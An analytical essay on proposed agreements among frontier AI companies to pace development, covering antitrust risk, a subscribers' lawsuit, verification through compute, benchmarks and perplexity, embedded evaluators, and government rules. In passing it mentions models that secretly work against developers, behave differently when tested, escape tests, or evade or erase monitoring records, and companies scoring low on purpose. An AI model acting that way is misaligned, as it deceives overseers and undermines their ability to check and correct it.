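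US law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a firm's business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and courts have often protected stock-market rules under such supervision from antitrust suits. Without government involvement, an equivalent body run by AI companies would have neither the power to expel a member from the market nor this legal protection.

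By early December the authority was apparently still a plan, but some companies had signed a broader text, the Paris call for AI safety and security, which France announced on 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts ten companies among the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), which describes the French announcement, counts seven. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down systems that go badly wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, and the French announcement mentioned no timetable or sanctions.

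Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia sent representatives to London on 4 December, when the Ditchley Foundation published ten principles for responsible AI. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that one of them requires humans always to be in control of the technology. Almost any company could accept that principle without changing its immediate plans.

| Arrangement | What it limits | Trigger | What follows a breach |
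|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Training and release, in extreme cases | Thresholds that each company sets | Criticism |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nothing | None | Nothing specific to pacing |
| Planned Standards Authority | Possibly release, through testing | Undecided | Undecided |
| Paris call, 2026 | Operation of systems that go badly wrong | A serious malfunction or emerging threat | No stated sanction |
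| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Progress beyond each threshold | Perplexity and other tests | Not specified |

Only OpenAI's proposal would create a joint limit on how fast capabilities advance, and no other company had publicly accepted it when OpenAI made it. This slow progress is some evidence for the pessimistic argument, although less than three months had passed since Amodei's essay. The companies also faced a legal risk that most models of an AI race leave out.

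### How the Sherman Act applies

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against agreements that restrict competition, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Because almost any contract restrains trade in some way, the Supreme Court has long held that the section prohibits only unreasonable restraints. A court judging a pacing agreement would have to answer several questions in order.

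A court would first ask whether the companies had agreed at all. Section 1 of the Sherman Act restricts shared understandings between companies, so a company may slow down by its own decision, even if it has noticed that others are slowing down too. But the mutual promise that would make companies feel safe enough to slow down also exposes them to a lawsuit.

Courts treat some kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal in themselves (*per se*) and do not ask whether they did any harm. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the damage.

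A pacing pact could fall into the stricter category. Holland & Knight say a court could see it as an output restriction, an agreement by competitors to limit the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce. They think even a compelling safety justification would probably not save a pact once a court had classified it as having no purpose except to restrict output. In 1990 the Supreme Court took this approach to lawyers for poor defendants in Washington who had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held the boycott illegal without weighing the lawyers' argument that better pay would improve the defence of the poor.

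The wording and structure of a pact therefore matter. Holland & Knight contrast a collective promise to slow down with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second would look very different to a court. But if the members of a research project privately understood that they should all slow down, they would still have made the agreement that the law forbids, whatever the pact said.

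Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can then point to benefits, and the plaintiff can reply that they could have achieved the same benefits in a less restrictive way. Holland & Knight call the choice between the two approaches decisive for pacing agreements. This view may be too optimistic about the rule of reason. A society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence even under the rule of reason, because it rested on the claim that competition was harmful.

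The case for pacing is that unrestrained competition makes AI more dangerous. A lawyer defending an agreement between developers would have to make a narrower argument, for example that common tests make AI more trustworthy and so attract more customers. That argument could work for a testing standard, but it would be much harder to make for a six-month pause, which would only make customers wait longer for a better product.

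Agreements between competitors can also lead to fines under European law. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, though all three had the technology to do so.

### What the research act covers

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint projects partial protection from antitrust law. Congress passed it in 1984 for research ventures and later extended it to production and standards bodies. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission in time, a successful private plaintiff can recover only actual damages from the venture, instead of the triple damages normally awarded in antitrust cases.

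If a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost 30 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the damage would be $360 million and the normal award would be three times that, $1.08 billion.

A joint laboratory for safety research could qualify, but a pause almost certainly would not, because the Act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements to restrict the members' other research, with a narrow exception for protecting confidential information. Standards bodies must follow open and balanced procedures to qualify, so three leading developers that wrote rules for the whole industry among themselves could easily fail the openness requirement. Even when a body qualifies, the limit on damages protects the body but generally not the competing companies that take part.

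### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini in the United States. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that customers will get less for their money as a result.

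The plaintiffs date most of the agreement to 12 September, when the four leaders publicly backed a slower pace, and trace its beginnings to the July statement by employees of frontier companies. They accept that each company may choose to slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. They object to what they call "collective restraint". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, bases the case partly on the value of a subscription, but he also argues that private agreements between profit-seeking companies would make AI more likely to escape human control.

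The July statement seems weak evidence, since its signatories asked a government for help, and American law generally protects joint appeals to government. The events of 12 September are more useful to the plaintiffs. But agreeing with an essay differs from agreeing to do something, and courts usually dismiss complaints that allege only similar behaviour. Hassabis had said the details were still open, and nobody had named a pace. Evidence of private promises would strengthen the plaintiffs' case. Business Today mentions that Altman hinted in an interview at private conversations with other AI leaders, though these may have concerned only safety standards.

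A subscriber would also have to show harm. OpenAI and Google both released new models in the following months, so the subscriber would have to prove that these would have been better, or arrived sooner, without the alleged agreement.

The case had made little progress by mid-November. In October, the subscribers opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to let the company split off, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That ruling did not settle whether the companies had made an illegal agreement. Even if the suit fails, it may make companies more cautious, because the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand internal messages and the companies' own lawyers will advise executives to write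 fewer of them.

### Does safety work need a waiver?

Amodei foresaw the problem and wanted the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least to enable their discussions. Huamani quotes his request for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could work together on safety without a waiver, according to Business Today.

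Both companies can be right, because they may be talking about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can compare methods for detecting a deceptive model without discussing when anyone will release a model. Amodei's essay described only some of the forms of coordination that would affect pacing as legally challenging. OpenAI's own proposal of November goes well beyond shared research. If the companies agreed not to cross a capability threshold until each had certain safeguards, they would be agreeing to limit their products, and it is much less clear that they could do this without a waiver.

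A promise by the Justice Department not to sue would give only partial protection, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs like the four subscribers could still bring antitrust suits. Full protection would require an act of Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has been investigating OpenAI, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. He feared that they would use it to collude and stifle competition.

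### Whom a slowdown would protect

There is ample precedent for Hawley's fear. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of devices that reduce exhaust pollution. The companies had described their joint work as cooperation against smog. They settled without admitting guilt.

The case against AI pacts starts with what the leading companies stand to gain. A company spends enormous sums to keep its model ahead, and if everyone slows down together, it can earn money from the same model for longer. The company in first place also keeps its lead without having to compete for it. Executives who meet regularly to discuss the timing of new models could also discuss prices. And if the leaders write the safety rules, they can choose tests that suit their own methods and define "frontier" so that a challenger has to pass those tests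 just as it becomes a threat.

Rules can keep small companies out even if nobody intends it. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, quotes Sacks's argument that audits and evaluations are fixed costs that large companies can absorb. If those costs were $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. 李 reports that some people in the industry worry that the planned Standards Authority could also become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

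On this view, if AI could give its owners as much power as the companies warn, the public should be especially reluctant to let a few of them decide together who may build it. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell a sincere safety pact from a cartel, because both slow progress and come with warnings about safety.

Defenders of pacing can reply that a slowdown by the leaders alone would help their challengers. Open-source models already limit what the leading companies can charge, and a six-month pause at the frontier would give those models time to catch up. The leaders would profit most from a pact that also held back everyone behind them. The effect on competition therefore depends on whom a rule restricts most. A cap on the largest training runs, or a waiting period before a new frontier model can help to build its successor, would restrict the leaders and leave small companies free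 to grow, whereas requiring a licence for every model would hinder small companies more than the leaders.

The reply does not fully answer the objection. A rule that now affects only the leaders will also affect any challenger that catches up with them, and it has to in order to prevent a disaster. Ya Libnan notes that AI safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards, and rules for those models would burden the companies that Sacks describes. Exemptions below a certain size, public money for testing and a standards board without a majority from the leading companies would reduce the burden, but the conflict of interest would remain as long as the leaders write the rules.

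In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposals were just a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. Each company could slow down on its own, and Anthropic's six-week delay in November was a small step in that direction. But even a sincere company in an assurance game would wait for its rivals before going much further, so a refusal would not prove that the proposals were insincere.

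### What companies can safely do together

No court has yet ruled on cooperation over the pace of AI, so any ranking by legal risk is partly a guess.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Would it slow anyone down? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint appeals for a new law | Very low | Only if the law passes |
| Sharing safety research and accident reports | Low, if companies leave out prices and product plans | No |
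| Common tests, with each company deciding how to respond | Low to moderate | A little, if testing delays a release |
| A joint rule against releasing models that fail | Moderate to high | It delays releases, but companies can still use the models internally |
| A joint pause or limit on training | High | Yes |

The safest forms of cooperation would mostly make AI development less dangerous without slowing it, which is still valuable. If one company tells the others how its agents escaped from a test, the others may avoid the same accident. But they may also avoid the pause that would have followed, so sharing such information could slightly speed up development.

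Companies could also try to get some of the effect of a pact without making one. Holland & Knight observe that a company can admit embedded evaluators without coordinating with its competitors. If every leading company did so, and the evaluators published whether the company was slowing down, each could watch the others and decide for itself. This might produce mutual restraint in an assurance game, though not in a prisoner's dilemma. The companies would have to describe their plans carefully, since a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same could look like an invitation to collude.

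## Checking that rivals keep an agreement

Reports from embedded evaluators would help companies hold back only if a company that kept racing could not easily hide it. In the milder version of the earlier two-developer game, a penalty above 41 deterred cheating when others had a 50% chance of noticing. With only a 10% chance, the penalty has to be above 205, more than twice what the race is worth.

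Secrecy also hurts companies that want to keep an agreement. In an assurance game, neither side wants to cheat, but a careful company that cannot prove it is careful looks to its rival like one racing in secret. Both problems appear in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and both get worse the longer it takes rivals to see each other's progress.

Unreliable checks can break an agreement too. Suppose five companies agree to slow down and all comply, but each has a 5% chance every year of being falsely accused of cheating. The chance of five years passing without a false accusation is 28%. If every accusation sent everyone back to racing, the pact would probably collapse even though nobody had cheated. Inspectors therefore need time to investigate before anyone retaliates.

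Public statements are a poor substitute for inspection. In its share prospectus, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic states that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". That is a sensible warning to investors, but rivals learn nothing from it about Anthropic's pace.

### What a rival would need to see

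To check whether a rival has slowed down, a developer would need to know what the rival is training, how capable its unreleased models are, and how much it uses AI to improve AI.

Outsiders mostly learn about training runs from leaks and estimates. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days. It also quotes an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, who estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total in early 2025. The analyst thought a run a hundred times larger than the previous generation's would need at least 200,000. A company can hardly hide that many chips, but it can say it is using them to serve customers. If an agreement limited the size of each run, a company could also train a model up to the limit, stop, and call the continuation a new run.

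Evaluators have seen some unreleased models. Each company that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and private information about the pace of progress. METR could publish only the private information that the companies approved. The report appeared on 19 May, and Anthropic has since been finishing a new model every one to two months, so a rival reading the report would have learned about a model that was no longer the company's best. A company could also finish its strongest model just after an inspection, or let evaluators test a model without the software tools that make it most useful.

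How far a company uses AI to improve AI is the hardest of the three to observe. Outsiders know something about this at Anthropic from METR's study, but METR had to rely partly on informal staff polls. If a pact banned fully automated research, a company could have one employee approve each step while AI systems did all the work. If it banned using new models for capabilities research, managers could classify the same work as safety research or product engineering.

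### Compute, benchmarks and perplexity

An agreement that limits the pace of development needs a way to measure that pace. Training compute is an attractive measure because it depends on physical chips, which inspectors can count. But Transformer reports that GPT-5 used less compute in pre-training than its predecessor, partly because researchers had found more efficient ways to improve a model. An inspector who tracked only compute would also have missed Anthropic's recent acceleration, which had other causes.

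Benchmark scores can reflect progress from any source, including better methods, but scores for released models can be misleading. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear only once METR included internal models. Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach full marks, so the members of a pact would have to keep agreeing on new ones.

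Companies normally try to get the highest benchmark scores they can, but if an agreement set a limit based on those scores, a company might prefer a low one and could get it by using a weak prompt or poor tools. The score may also be unreliable if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates the proposal to 22 November. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token (a word or part of a word). A model that was always certain and always right would score 0.

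Pachocki published scores on code that OpenAI had written for its own use and kept out of the training data. If he used natural logarithms, as is usual, the scores correspond to these average probabilities (geometric means):

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
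| A more recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot name |

Pachocki wants developers to reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI before they cross a first agreed limit. One example would be a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

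He also lists the weaknesses of his measure. The most serious one for a pact is that perplexity misses gains from later training. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own scores show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, because nearly all the progress between them came after pre-training. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model that many people found disappointing, while allowing the far more capable GPT-5.2.

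Developers also cannot compare scores directly if their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 200 for each. If one model divides the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which would give both models about 0.29. Developers would still need a shared test text that none of them had used in training.

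Microsoft has already published a comparable score. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code, using the same tokens, and got 0.819. That is close to the score for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most developers cannot repeat this comparison because they lack access to OpenAI's code.

Nobody knows the lowest perplexity score a model could reach, since some text is inherently unpredictable. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger jumps in ability as models approach this floor. He acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Any limit would therefore be partly a guess about where the danger begins.

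Perplexity is still useful alongside the other measures because it can show efficiency gains that a chip count would not show. Benchmarks can show improvements from the later stages of training. But unless someone independent can check, a company could report a false result on any of these measures, or test a weaker model than its best.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic described its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

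Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question the removal without revealing the information. METR has said its report will describe the scope and limits of its access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

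METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is creating.

| Tier | Access | Control of publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve the report | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Middle | More information | The evaluator needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | None named |
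| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face and others.

These terms could allow METR to check some of Anthropic's promises about pace. For example, if internal records show which models researchers use, METR could check whether the company keeps to its 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research. But some efficiency gains come from changes to model architecture, which METR cannot see.

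### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's first agreements, signed on 16 November, are much narrower. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes what each of the four organisations will do.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
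| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed; a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring is still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that are only for internal use |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly helps OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

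This is valuable safety work, but thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A rival could read all their reports and still not know whether OpenAI had slowed down.

The assessors also have less access to the company than employees do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

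OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI calls this the first phase, so it is too early to tell whether he is right. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord of September. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the accord, but it does not specify how independent evaluations should work.

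Evaluators need reliable internal records as well as permission to read them. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outside experts spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. The experts found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. If AI agents can evade monitoring or delete its records, an evaluator might miss a breach even at a company that is trying to be honest.

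### The dispute over publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals.

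Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

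On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. More than 200 researchers had already signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's terms for METR meet much of this demand for openness. OpenAI's rule about unapproved employees is hard to reconcile with private interviews, since someone who wants to report a breach may not want the company to know about the conversation.

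### Can evaluators be independent?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and can decide not to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, argued that companies can use this control over access to influence what evaluators report. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected their judgement in writing, editing and redacting their report. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But a visit planned for two days took six, and they received more complete records only during the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

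Evaluators' personal and commercial ties to the companies add to the concern. Evaluators and the companies' safety staff belong to a small field, and Anthropic offered a job to a member of the METR team that was studying Anthropic. thezvi mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of OpenAI's assessors. Goodfire reportedly declined. Even so, evaluators may find it hard to criticise a company that could one day make their staff rich.

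METR's defenders can point to its funding and its record. The companies do not pay for its assessments, and in August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could survive the loss of a partnership. It has also publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports. After the first criticism, Anthropic planned changes to its report, and METR published its original review next to the updated one and explained the differences.

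METR's record is good evidence that it will contradict a company. But Anthropic could accept criticism of a risk report without much loss. If METR announced that Anthropic was secretly breaking a pact, Anthropic might face penalties and lose its rivals' cooperation, so it would have a much stronger reason to end the arrangement. A contract that Anthropic could not cancel early would help, as would a common fund to pay evaluators and an outside body to choose them.

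### The comparison with bank supervisors

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The most obvious difference is size. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, whereas large banks get teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice.

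Even with a larger team, METR would lack the legal powers over Anthropic that a bank supervisor has over a bank. American law allows federal examiners to inspect a bank's affairs thoroughly and question people under oath. The bank cannot choose its regulator's examiners or send them away. If the examiners find serious problems, regulators can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives.

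This difference makes publication much more important for AI evaluators. Bank examiners usually keep their findings confidential, which can work because their agency can act on them. An evaluator without legal powers can influence a company mainly by telling the public what it found, so each redaction reduces the pressure it can apply.

Legal powers do not guarantee good supervision. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not acted forcefully enough on those they found. AI evaluators could make the same mistakes, especially if they must judge a danger that nobody has seen before.

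### What disclosure tells competitors

Pachocki admits that publishing perplexity scores gives OpenAI's competitors a clearer picture of its position, but he thinks the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighs this. Anthropic made the opposite choice when it redacted much of METR's evidence.

The two companies were deciding about different kinds of information. A score shows how good a model is, while an account of what drives the speedup could help a rival repeat it. But even a score can help competitors, since OpenAI's figures show large gains from pre-training in 2026 after years of little change, which could encourage rivals to invest more in pre-training. A company may also learn from a score that it is almost level with the leader, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge leads both sides to cut safety.

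Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, argues that Anthropic should publish its own perplexity scores, because OpenAI's decision shows that such scores cannot be very sensitive. Anthropic may have a legal reason to wait. thezvi notes that the quiet period after its share offering lasts until 14 December, and that investors could ask why its prospectus left the scores out. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that it has something to hide.

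Disclosure could do more harm than good if it made everyone much faster. In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a yearly hazard of 8%, two firms could keep to a safe pace if they could see each other clearly. But if what they learned from each other raised both firms' top speed by more than 30% without also speeding up safety research, they could not keep to a safe pace permanently, however clearly they saw each other.

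A company could avoid much of this problem by giving the details to an evaluator, who would tell rivals only whether the company had stayed within the agreed limits. Rivals do not need to know how a model works to decide whether to keep an agreement. But everyone would then have to trust the evaluator's judgement, as they already do with the redacted parts of METR's study.

An evaluator that worked at several companies would also hold secrets from all of them, which would make it a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. To prevent leaks, the companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees watch embedded teams, and barring evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at another. METR now has agreements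 with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban evidently does not apply to whole organisations. If it applied to individuals, no single evaluator could see inside two rivals at once, and it would be harder to tell whether both were keeping to the same limit.

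## What governments can add, and their own rivalry

An embedded evaluator can report that a company broke a promise, but it cannot fine the company or stop its next training run. A government can do both, and it can also bind developers that made no promises. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI called in November for common industry standards so that companies that take longer to test and secure their systems do not lose out to faster ones. Such standards protect slower companies only if the faster ones have to follow them.

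### How a binding rule changes the game

In the milder version of the earlier two-developer game, a developer that races instead of taking care gains 20.5 if its rival is careful and 23 if its rival also races. Suppose a law requires both to be careful, and a developer that races can expect to lose 25 in fines. Racing is then the worse choice whatever the rival does, so both developers take care without needing to trust each other. Each gets 47.5, up from 40 when both raced, and neither pays a fine.

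In the more serious version, an expected fine above 10 is enough to deter racing, since a developer gains from racing only if its rival is also racing. The law also restrains a developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated, because it applies even if that developer refuses to sign a pact.

A law that binds only one of the two developers may do little good. In the milder version, the bound developer gets 17, its rival gets 68, and the risk of disaster falls only from 20% to 15%. In the graver version, however, the unbound developer also takes care once it knows that the law holds its rival to a careful pace, because it then gets 47.5 from care and 40 from racing. Whether a law has to cover every developer therefore depends on what those it leaves out would do if they were sure the others had slowed down.

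### How large a fine has to be

Breaking a rule is profitable if the gain from going early is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. The European Union's AI Act caps the fine for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

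Suppose a company sells €50 billion a year, and a new model would raise its sales by 20%, with half of the increase being profit. Each week of required testing it skips would earn it about €96 million in extra profit. How likely detection must be to deter the company depends on how fast it has been growing, because the fine is a share of the previous year's turnover.

| Testing skipped | Extra profit | No growth (fine up to €1.5 billion) | 3.5-fold growth (up to €429 million) | Tenfold growth (up to €150 million) |
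|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | €96 million | Above 6% | Above 22% | Above 64% |
| 4 weeks | €385 million | Above 26% | Above 90% | No chance is enough |
| 8 weeks | €769 million | Above 51% | No chance is enough | No chance is enough |
| 16 weeks | €1,538 million | No chance is enough | No chance is enough | No chance is enough |

The maximum fine is about eleven days' turnover for a company with steady sales, which could deter it from skipping a short test if inspectors are reasonably good. But it is about one day's turnover for a company growing tenfold a year. Frontier developers have been growing roughly that fast, so the fine may be too small to matter to them, even if it looks enormous in euros.

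The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a stronger tool than the fine. If Europe accounted for a fifth of this company's sales, eight weeks without European sales would reduce its revenue by about €1.5 billion, as much as the largest fine in the table.

### What the existing rules require

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, testing models itself and imposing fines. The law also covers American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU.

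But the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, which is the stage where companies gain a research lead. A company could use a new model internally for months to build the next one without coming under most of these duties.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It must also send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, which partly fills the gap in the European law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

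The fines under the California and New York laws are tiny compared with Europe's. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, which a company with yearly sales of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes. New York can impose $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The laws therefore rely mainly on embarrassment, which companies can limit. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps a different policy "for real".

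President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four duties. Each company is to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
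- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all of this.

The Accord has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model. The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning the four duties into law later.

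CNA (2026) reported that the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have had a board committee meet to review its compliance. Public dates make it easier to see which companies are late, but a company could meet every date and still develop AI as fast as it can.

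| Rule | Main duties | Largest penalty | Does it limit pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | 3% of turnover or €15 million, and withdrawal from the EU market | No, though the Commission can hold back a model |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
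| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | None | No |

All four could slow a company a little, because testing and security take staff and time. But none stops a company from training a more capable model once it has met the requirements, or limits how fast AI may improve AI.

### Amodei's five principles

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that would limit pace. It would apply to companies at or near the frontier, and he based it on five principles:

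1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release. It would disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training and internal use as well as release.
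3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them. They could work for the government or for a licensed private organisation.
4. **A speed limit.** After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would wait before using it to improve later models. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing.** A qualified agency would set thresholds of capability and state what safety and security a company needs before crossing each one.

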